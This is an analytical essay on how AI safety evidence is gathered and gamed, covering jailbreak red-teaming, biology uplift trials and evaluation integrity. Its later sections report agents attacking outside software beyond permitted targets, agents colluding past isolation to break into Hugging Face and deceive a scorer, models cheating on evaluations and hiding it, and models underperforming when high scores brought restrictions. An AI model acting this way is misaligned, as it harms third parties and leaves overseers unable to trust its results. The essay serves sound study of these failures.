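The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests developers' safeguards by trying to break them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. In two tests on biological misuse, an expert broke the first system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak.

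That is good evidence of improvement, but a single discovery time is a very noisy measurement. If discoveries come at random at a constant average rate, one discovery after 7 hours is compatible with a true average from about 2 to 280 hours. The discovery times of two equally secure systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more in only about 5% of comparisons, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

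In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak against GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing that model, often within hours. These results don't show that safeguards stopped improving, because they come from cybersecurity, while biology is one of the best-defended areas. The times also depend on the testers' skill and access. For GPT-5.6, testers could read the exact policy and the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations, which an ordinary attacker wouldn't see.

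Access may also explain an apparent conflict with FAR.AI's results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000, while a few hours of an expert's time would normally cost much less. But FAR.AI presumably had a less detailed view of the safeguards, and OpenAI had already worked on fixing the jailbreaks that AISI reported.

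### Fixing only the reported failures

OpenAI also searched automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With the safeguards on, the best jailbreak it found let the model complete 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model completed none of the tasks with the same jailbreak, but this result applies only to that jailbreak. AISI expected further testing to find jailbreaks similar to those it had already reported.

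Suppose a system has 1,000 weaknesses that are equally easy to find, a red team finds 20, and the developer fixes only those. The same 20 attacks now fail, but a new team of equal skill will find about 20 others. If each fix had also closed nine related weaknesses, 800 would remain and the new team would find about 16. Repeating the original attacks gives a perfect score in both cases, so only new attacks can show whether the fixes were broad.

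This is causal Goodhart, because the developer improves the result mostly by acting on the measured failures. Unlike training on leaked test answers, each fix does make the system slightly safer. The improvement can be larger than you would expect from the number of fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples.

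OpenAI's figures allow a rough check on how far improvements against a familiar attacker carry over to other attacks. The company trains and tests its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Failures on the test with planted instructions fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold improvement, apparently between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. On Gray Swan's attacks, the rate of failure within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, which is only about a 3.5-fold improvement per attempt if attempts are independent. The comparison is loose because the scenarios differ, but training against the attacker used in the test would produce this pattern. OpenAI guards against the problem in its fixed set of jailbreak prompts by taking half of them from an attacker that it did not use for training.

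Once someone collects successful attacks into a benchmark, the benchmark has the weaknesses of any fixed test. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of the attacks in one of OpenAI's older collections and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them, so OpenAI stopped using it. Gray Swan's collection could become less useful too. After the competition with 464 participants, the organizers gave each developer the attacks on its own models. This helps developers fix their models, but if Gray Swan also shared attacks after later competitions, scores on its 1,810 attacks partly measure whether developers used that data. Dziemian and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which adaptive attackers easily got past defenses whose reported attack success rates were zero.

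### Testers who lag behind attackers

A red team's findings are a guide to what attackers of similar skill could do, but they may be a poor guide to what more skilled attackers could do. This is an extremal Goodhart problem because the danger comes from attackers outside the range of skill that the red team's evidence covers.

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks that succeeded against one model also worked on others. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A red team that had developed its attacks on weak models could therefore have found no vulnerabilities in Opus 4.5, even though better attackers broke it in a third of the scenarios.

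A developer that tests a model only with fixed attack methods can get good results and overestimate the model's safety. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used automated attackers with 7,826 harmful goals, and a panel of three AI judges checked each apparent success. Attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way almost always failed. Most of the remaining successes came from attackers that adjusted their approach after each reply.

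Testers can also have advantages over real attackers. In the Gray Swan competition, they saw the whole conversation before the attack, so the published success rates could be too high for attackers who lack that information. But they had only one turn to influence the agent, so the rates could be too low for attackers who can keep adapting during a conversation.

Even skilled testers mostly look for the kinds of failure they already know about. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test that AISI designed after AI agents attacked real companies during security exercises. AISI gave the model a security exercise in a simulated environment, with the programs that normally block cyberattacks switched off, and recorded whether it went beyond the permitted targets without anyone trying to trick it. Astra completed an attack on outside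 software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

This result is an average rate of misbehavior under ordinary instructions, so it supports a different claim from a jailbreak search. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may act differently when it notices it is in a simulation. AISI also called finding failures with no precedent in earlier models an urgent open question. Before the summer's incidents, a red team might well have missed failures of this kind because it had no reason to look for them.

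### Effort that is easy to report

A rule can specify hours or numbers of findings more easily than it can specify skill. OpenAI reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated jailbreak searching for GPT-5.6, and an estimated 200,000 for one part of the search on Astra. The Astra figure counts only the compute that the tested model used, and OpenAI's newer attackers use compute more efficiently, so the search on Astra may have been more thorough. A rule that required 500,000 GPU-hours could reject the Astra search and accept one in which a weak attacker ran for months.

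The number of findings depends on what counts as a separate finding. In the Gray Swan competition, 63 nearly identical attacks could count as 63 findings or as one. The overall success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants made 271,588 attempts and, after seeing the replies, submitted 67,634 for judging, of which 8,648 passed. The success rate can correctly be reported as 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

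Ulurmak and Kurban don't treat a high success rate as stronger evidence when the attempt budget or the judge is unclear, and they want researchers to state attempt budgets in advance. Doing so prevents a developer from stopping the search while the result still looks good, but the developer can still choose a small budget.

### Who sets the terms

Scope alone can determine the result of a red-teaming engagement. AISI found it much easier to jailbreak models outside biological misuse, so a developer that limits an engagement to biology will probably get its most flattering report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI among the developers that exclude jailbreaks from their public reporting programs. They argue that Google's alternative, feedback buttons inside the product, doesn't let researchers describe the method behind a jailbreak.

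Access affects how many weaknesses a team can find in the time available. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organizations generous access, showing them the monitor's reasoning and immediate feedback on which safeguards had reacted. They received this access about five weeks before the launch. OpenAI says that it has worked with such organizations over many launches and that they don't have to start from scratch each time. That experience is valuable, but a firm that hopes for the next contract also has a reason not to be too difficult.

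The system people use may have changed since it was tested. The Decoder reports that after AISI broke GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which a conclusion holds and withdraw it when those conditions no longer hold.

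The developer can also influence what happens to a finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers dispute the severity of jailbreaks, grade them against rubrics that outsiders cannot see, and decide alone when to fix them. The bounty programs at OpenAI and Anthropic for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse forbid participants to publish their findings without permission, even after a fix. Both writers have reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, so they are involved in the dispute they describe.

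The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released a first common framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. This should make findings easier to compare, although developers still write the scale used to rate their own failures.

### Evidence or show

Sceptics think red-teaming is mainly for show. Developers like to announce that a model withstood outside testing, but a clean report from a small, friendly engagement is almost worthless as evidence. Bad findings don't necessarily change anything either. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after AISI had broken its safeguards in every round. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also objected that producing harmful text with a jailbreak doesn't show that a reader could have used the text.

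Defenders of red-teaming reply that an adaptive tester changes the test each time, so a developer cannot memorize the attacks in advance. When OpenAI worked with AISI on biological safeguards in 2025, AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tried again. Their teams met about once a week from May until the release of GPT-5 in August, according to OpenAI. Gray Swan's competition applies the same principle on a larger scale. It had taken place six times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and the organizers had promised new scenarios and the latest models each time.

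AISI's continued reporting of failures supports the defenders' view that red-teaming is not only for show. Those reports are strong evidence of danger, because a single working jailbreak proves that a system can be jailbroken. The sceptics are right that readers can learn little from a report of no failures unless it gives the budget, the testers' skill and the test conditions. Repeated testing can provide evidence of safety if new testers with similar skill and access need more effort to break each successive release. The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours is evidence of this kind, though it comes from only two systems.

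So far, developers have had good reason to want red teams to succeed, because it is better to learn about a weakness from a tester than from a criminal. But when permission to release depends on a clean report, a finding can block the release, so the developer benefits if the search fails. It is difficult to prepare a model for particular attacks when the tester adapts, so the easiest remaining way to get a good report is to change the terms of the search.

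Modest changes to a red-teaming exercise could produce a clean report without making the system any safer, even if every tester works honestly. Suppose each attack attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success. A red team that makes 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of finding nothing. If the developer cuts the budget to 100 attempts, the chance of a clean report rises to 61%. If it hires three teams to make 100 attempts each and publishes only the most favorable report, the chance rises to 94%.

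Red-teaming therefore seems to shift adversarial Goodhart from the test items to the terms of the engagement more than it resists it. Of the four mechanisms, adversarial Goodhart is probably the most damaging when red-teaming is a compliance target. Weak testers and narrow fixes also produce misleading results, but a regulator can expose both by bringing in a better team, provided the developer can't keep that team out. This is inferred from the format and from how developers currently arrange testing. No study has compared the same team's findings under its own terms and under a developer's.

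One recent case suggests that attaching consequences to red-teaming findings can also improve the terms offered to researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, over an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks. Anthropic then opened a reporting program for cyber jailbreaks that anyone can use without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with the company. Anthropic's program for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks, where there had been no comparable intervention, remained closed.

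## Uplift trials

Uplift trials test whether a jailbreak would help anyone, which red-teaming does not show. They come closer to measuring harm than the other formats, but they are so slow that developers have usually released better models before the results appear.

### What random assignment can settle

Researchers draw lots to decide which participants can use AI. Those who can are the treatment arm, and the others, who usually have an ordinary internet connection, are the control arm. The researchers compare the arms on an endpoint, an outcome they chose beforehand, such as completing a set of tasks. They can report the difference U, as defined earlier, or a risk ratio:

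risk ratio = success rate with AI / success rate without AI

If 20% succeed with AI and 10% without it, U is 10 percentage points and the risk ratio is 2.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or determined than people who don't. It makes the two arms alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. If the arms then differ by more than chance would explain, access to AI must have caused the difference.

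Random assignment can't show whether performance in the trial predicts harm. The participants are volunteers, the tasks are safe substitutes, and a real attacker would also need materials and persistence. Nobody can check the trials against real cases either, because AI-enabled biological attacks haven't happened yet, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* pointed out in early 2026. The best available link between trial results and harm is a set of forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a trial showed a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. The two figures would be consistent if, for example, a quarter of today's risk came from people who became five times as likely to succeed with AI (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2).

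A trial also measures an average, but the harm might come from one unusually capable user. If one novice in 200 could do real damage with AI, a treatment arm of 77 people would have a 68% chance of including no such person.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial in a biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which the non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that stand in for part of the work of making a virus. None of the tasks involved a dangerous virus. The 77 people in the treatment arm could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The 76 in the control arm had the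 internet, but the researchers blocked every AI tool that they knew of, including AI summaries in search engines. Nobody taught either group the techniques. The staff who judged the work didn't know which arm it came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the trial's endpoint, for a risk ratio of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

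Since so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The treatment arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes this as a positive trend, which seems fair, but the trial was not designed to measure it.

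### A larger effect on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much bigger difference for work done on a computer. The data company Scale AI and the non-profit SecureBio had 57 novices work on eight sets of biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4 times. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (1 to 19 at 5% accuracy) instead of the accuracy rates.

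| | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Physical laboratory tasks | Problems on a computer |
| Assignment | Random | Alternating for 10 people, random for 47 |
| Success with AI | 5.2% | About 17% |
| Success without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Reported ratio (95% interval) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

The computer study was less rigorous. Ten people answered the questions in six of the eight sets, switching between working with and without AI in a fixed order. A few of them found questions and answers from two public tests online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those tests early. The gain is still too large to be due to chance, and it appeared in seven of the eight sets. In the other set, the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and people did about as well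 without AI (58%) as with it (53%). Part of the benefit of AI may therefore come from helping people find the right source.

Models alone often beat the novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge, the best model scored 60.5% by itself, while assisted novices scored 42.2%. Newer models have widened the gap. On a virology test where assisted novices scored 28%, the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

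### What the two results imply for written tests

Both results can be right because they concern different work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. An AI model can answer a question outright but can't handle equipment for someone. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial said that YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

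Written tests therefore look like a poor proxy for the danger from novices. People who score well on a written biology test can usually also work in a laboratory, because the same training produced both abilities. A model lets an untrained person give the same answers. This resembles causal Goodhart, since AI raises the score without improving hands-on skill. That is an inference from the two studies, though Hong and colleagues also conclude that written tests may overstate the effect of AI in a laboratory. A regulator relying on written tests would then be too cautious, which is safer than underestimating the danger.

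Lack of hands-on skill doesn't explain the whole gap, however. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked at a planning step that people can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the treatment arm as completing this step, but the researchers found from the notebooks that only 29 had a workable plan. Of those 29, 12 went on to complete the task, so the success rate at the bench was as high as 41%, not the 21% implied by the original figures.

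Many of the failed plans followed bad advice from the models. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of 2025 did much worse when a question was poorly phrased, and novices phrased many questions poorly. Written tests would miss this weakness because experts write their questions.

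### How large an effect the trial could detect

Active Site's researchers planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, 75 people per arm would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Outside experts and forecasters expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were around 6%, which left very few successes to compare.

The researchers would have called a lead for the treatment arm significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. With five successes in the control arm, this meant at least 13 successes among the 77 people with AI, or 17%. But if AI had raised the true success rate to exactly 17%, luck would have left the treatment arm short of 13 nearly half the time. To have an 80% chance of detection, the true rate must be higher. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each arm is

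n = [1.645 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the success rate without AI, p₂ is the rate with AI, and p is the average of the two. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. With 77 people per arm and p₁ at 6.6%, p₂ has to be about 20%.

The trial would therefore probably have detected an effect only if AI had at least tripled the success rate. The researchers similarly calculated a 36% chance of detection if AI doubled the odds of success and a 73% chance if it tripled them. A trial would need about 250 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

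A significant result from a trial this small usually overstates the effect. With five successes in the control arm, the AI arm needed at least thirteen for the difference to be significant, which is a risk ratio of about 2.6. If AI had doubled the success rate, the result would have been either non-significant or an overestimate. This is regressional Goodhart, because paying attention only to significant results selects for luck.

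An AI developer that wants to show its model adds no danger benefits from a trial too small to detect an effect, whereas a drug company, which has to show that its drug works, is hurt by one. With ten people per arm and a 6.6% success rate without AI, a trial would have only about a 6% chance of detecting a tripling of that rate. The other 94% of the time, the developer could truthfully report no significant uplift. The very wide confidence interval would show that the trial was too small, but a rule based only on statistical significance would still accept the result.

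### Developers' own trials

In practice, developers have used groups of about ten. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had reported an uplift trial. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten contractors up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

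According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a 2024 experiment with basic laboratory procedures found no evidence that Claude helped. The later planning trial had small groups, but Anthropic still found that people with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored higher and made fewer serious mistakes. Anthropic then turned on stronger safeguards for Opus 4. A detailed grade carries more information than a pass or a fail, so a small trial can detect a large effect. But a written plan is another proxy, with the same weakness as a written test.

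Anthropic ran two trials of this type for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *Section 2*, another page of the notes on that model's system card, reports that the protocols people wrote with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, and that none was complete. The averages with two older models were 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5, so either it was worse at this task or differences of about one failure are within the noise. If they are within the noise, the 1.3-failure improvement from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview is not much more reliable.

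### Results that go out of date

Four new leading models appeared during the Active Site trial, according to one of its co-authors, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. The paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. Developers typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and planning a release.

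By November, Rodriguez and colleagues had reported that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had caused the participants' plans to fail, and Anthropic had written that its assessments showed Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift in biology. The trial tested older models, so this doesn't contradict its finding, but a reader who still relied on that finding would misjudge the current risk.

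Users' experience with AI also changes. The treatment arm had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of its members never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. People who have used these systems daily for two years may get more out of the same model. But participants who used AI more didn't do better on the one task where the researchers could check, so researchers can't assume that experience helps.

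Keeping the control arm away from AI is also getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines and web pages now contain AI output and that participants may use commercial models after hours. In the Active Site trial, only four people in the control arm admitted to using AI occasionally. If one in five people in that arm had used it as effectively as the treatment arm, a tripling of the success rate would have looked like a little more than a doubling, and the chance of detecting the effect would have dropped from about 80% to about 60%.

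Researchers could drop the AI-free control arm and compare each new model with the previous one. Those trials would measure the improvement between models rather than the total uplift over having no AI, and they could miss small improvements that add up to a large one. If four successive releases raised novices' success rate from 7% to 10%, 13%, 16% and then 20%, a trial of each step with 77 people per arm would have roughly a 15% chance of detecting the increase. There would be about an even chance that all four trials found no increase, even though the success rate had almost tripled.

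### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR's trials of programmers show how quickly this problem can ruin a design. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who expected AI to speed them up, as Fortune reported. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the ones on which they could use AI. The tasks on which AI was allowed took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

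METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks these estimates probably understate the time saved and calls them an unreliable signal.

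METR had trouble running the trial because developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them unaided. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to take part.

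If developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most, a trial can miss much of AI's effect. If AI halves the time for 40% of tasks and saves 5% on the rest, the average saving is 23% when all the tasks take equally long. If developers withhold three-quarters of the tasks that AI would halve, the measured saving falls to about 11%. METR's data fit this pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected to go much faster with AI, which are the tasks they had most reason to withhold.

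METR is considering several new designs. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to accept the control condition, and METR could set the tasks instead of letting developers choose them. It could also assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but then even more people might refuse to join. Asking people how much AI helps costs less than any of these designs but is less reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown, and by 2 a year later. Value isn't the same as speed, so the slowdown and the survey estimates could both be accurate. But METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

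Two education studies from autumn 2026 offer partial answers. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) ran four-week trials in English schools, using software that handled random assignment and analysis for the teachers. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) added newly randomized courses in each of three terms, which let it account for students' changing use of AI. Something similar might work for hazardous skills. The METR post on the Active Site trial proposes in-depth trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model, and perhaps a continuous trial that keeps recruiting as new models appear. It adds that this makes sense only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which isn't possible once a model's weights are public.

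### Choices that decide the result

The Active Site data could be reported as showing uplift or no uplift, depending on the endpoint. Completion of all three core tasks shows no uplift. But on one of those tasks, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. The researchers had named completion of all three tasks as their endpoint beforehand, so readers know to treat that as the main result. A developer that chose its endpoint after seeing the data could report whichever result it preferred, a practice known in medicine as outcome switching. Even a developer that chooses in advance can pick an endpoint so difficult that almost nobody reaches it in either arm, and U will then be close to zero however much the model helps.

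Changing an endpoint can be legitimate. Active Site's researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the sessions had ended, because the materials they had supplied made the original mark unrealistic. Nobody on the team making the decision knew yet who had been in which arm, so they couldn't use the change to favor either arm. The trial also had outside adjudicators. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

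A trial's result also depends on who takes part and how motivated they are. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. A trial limited to novices would miss that. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that the right incentives may dramatically affect performance. Active Site paid a bonus for finishing the study, while most people answering written questions for Scale AI received an hourly wage with no reward for right answers. A developer that wanted to find little uplift could recruit unmotivated novices and give them no training to use the model.

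A trial could also leave the safeguards on. This would measure the product as sold, which is reasonable, but the result would hold only until someone found a jailbreak. In the Scale AI study, about nine in ten participants with AI access gave no sign of trouble with safeguards, so leaving them on may not have changed much at the time.

Anthropic decides how much uplift is too much for its own models, setting the thresholds and judging the models against them. The lower threshold, CB-1, covers meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background in making a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. A trial with novices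 can't show whether a model reaches CB-2. According to the METR post, trials with teams of experts will probably be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes from a pilot that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe how AI changes what people do. It argues that regulators don't currently need a single go or no-go answer from these studies. The Active Site trial gives some support to this descriptive approach, because its records of conversations and intermediate steps were more informative than its endpoint. But a compliance target requires a go or no-go decision, and a developer could describe the same observations as either alarming or reassuring.

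### Age, noise and gaming

So far, uplift trials have lost their value mainly by going out of date. Noise may cause a larger error at publication, but that error doesn't grow, and the confidence interval shows how large it is. The result doesn't show how much models and users have changed since the trial. If models have improved, an old finding of no uplift understates the risk.

Of the four mechanisms, ageing most resembles extremal Goodhart, because people apply a trial's result to models outside the range tested. It isn't strictly a Goodhart effect, since it happens even if nobody uses the trial to make decisions.

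There is no comparable evidence of gaming. The one developer trial known to have changed a decision led Anthropic to adopt safeguards it could have avoided. But Anthropic was following a voluntary policy. Developers would have a much stronger incentive to skew a trial's design if a rule made their permission to release a model depend on trials they designed themselves. Adversarial Goodhart could then become the main problem, with developers exploiting the other two weaknesses. They could make a finding of no uplift more likely by running a small trial, choosing a difficult endpoint, recruiting inexperienced users or citing a trial of last year's model.

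Nobody has repeated the Active Site trial with newer models, so it is still unknown how quickly a trial's results become outdated. The reanalysis shows that newer models give better advice, but not that novices would now succeed. A repeat could separate the effect of better models from that of more practised users by including a third arm that uses the models of 2025, if their developers still offer them. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, according to the METR post, so adding models for the same participants to use is straightforward, though a separate arm would also need more participants.

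## Models that recognise or exploit their tests

Developers, contractors and evaluators can game a test, but a model can also make its own score misleading. It may exploit the scoring to get credit for a task it hasn't done, or behave differently when something suggests that it is being tested. Its developer may not know this is happening, and may be the first to draw a wrong conclusion from the score.

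### Habit or strategy

Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing automatic checks. If a shortcut also passes the check, training strengthens the shortcut, and the model may keep using it wherever it applies. This is causal Goodhart, because training has raised the score without improving the skill the check was meant to measure. It becomes adversarial Goodhart when the model adjusts its behavior based on information about the scorer or the score's consequences.

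A model can count as adversarial without being conscious. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that a system only has to act as if it were reasoning strategically. They cite an experiment in which researchers tried to weed out digital organisms that copied themselves too fast by measuring their speed during particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to copy slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time, though nobody had planned it. Volkswagen, by contrast, programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run cleaner until it was over, so the developer was gaming the test even though the car's software detected it.

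An evaluator can distinguish habitual from strategic behaviour by changing what the model is told about the scoring while keeping the task the same. Only strategic behaviour should change in response. The models that scored lower when told that high scores would bring restrictions were behaving strategically in this sense.

### An agent built to cheat

In April 2026, Hao Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley showed how high an AI agent can score just by exploiting the way benchmarks are scored. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent they built for this purpose scored 100%, or very nearly, on six of eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving a single task. The researchers blame a general failure to isolate the scoring from the agent being tested.

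Because the team designed its agent for this purpose, the study shows what is possible but not how often ordinary models do it or how much of any published score is false. But ordinary models do sometimes cheat when it is easy. Buntz also cites a 2025 METR finding that older models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cheated in as many as 100% of runs on certain tasks where they could see the scoring function.

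### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organizations, spend six days on its premises studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

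The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

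Within hours, the models had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They then spent days trying to learn about the scorer and deceive it, because the benchmark's published paper had led them to expect that it would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so submitting the flags would have earned full marks. METR concludes that the main motive for the attack was to learn about the scorer and deceive it, rather than to steal answers.

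That makes it an unusually clear case of adversarial Goodhart. If the agents had only been in the habit of taking shortcuts, they would probably have stopped after submitting the flags. Instead, they acted on a mistaken belief about how the score would be decided. OpenAI had no obvious interest in a false result, since it was trying to measure its own models.

The investigation can't show how common such behavior is. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR studied those that used the message board. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The investigators didn't establish what the agents finally submitted, so the effect on scores is unknown. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, and it made mistakes and had taken part in the attack.

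### How often models cheat unprompted

AISI has looked for unprompted cheating in its own cybersecurity evaluations. It tested five models with 475 runs each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). All five attempted to cheat in some runs. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, so AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* attributes much of the behavior to how developers train their models.

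Cheating rates also vary greatly between models in Gray Swan's public tracker, which launched in December 2026 and includes a test of cheating across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

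Even the low rates matter for an agent that works all day. An agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities. But a 4% rate could come from a model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others, and its developer would then need to fix one specific habit rather than a general tendency.

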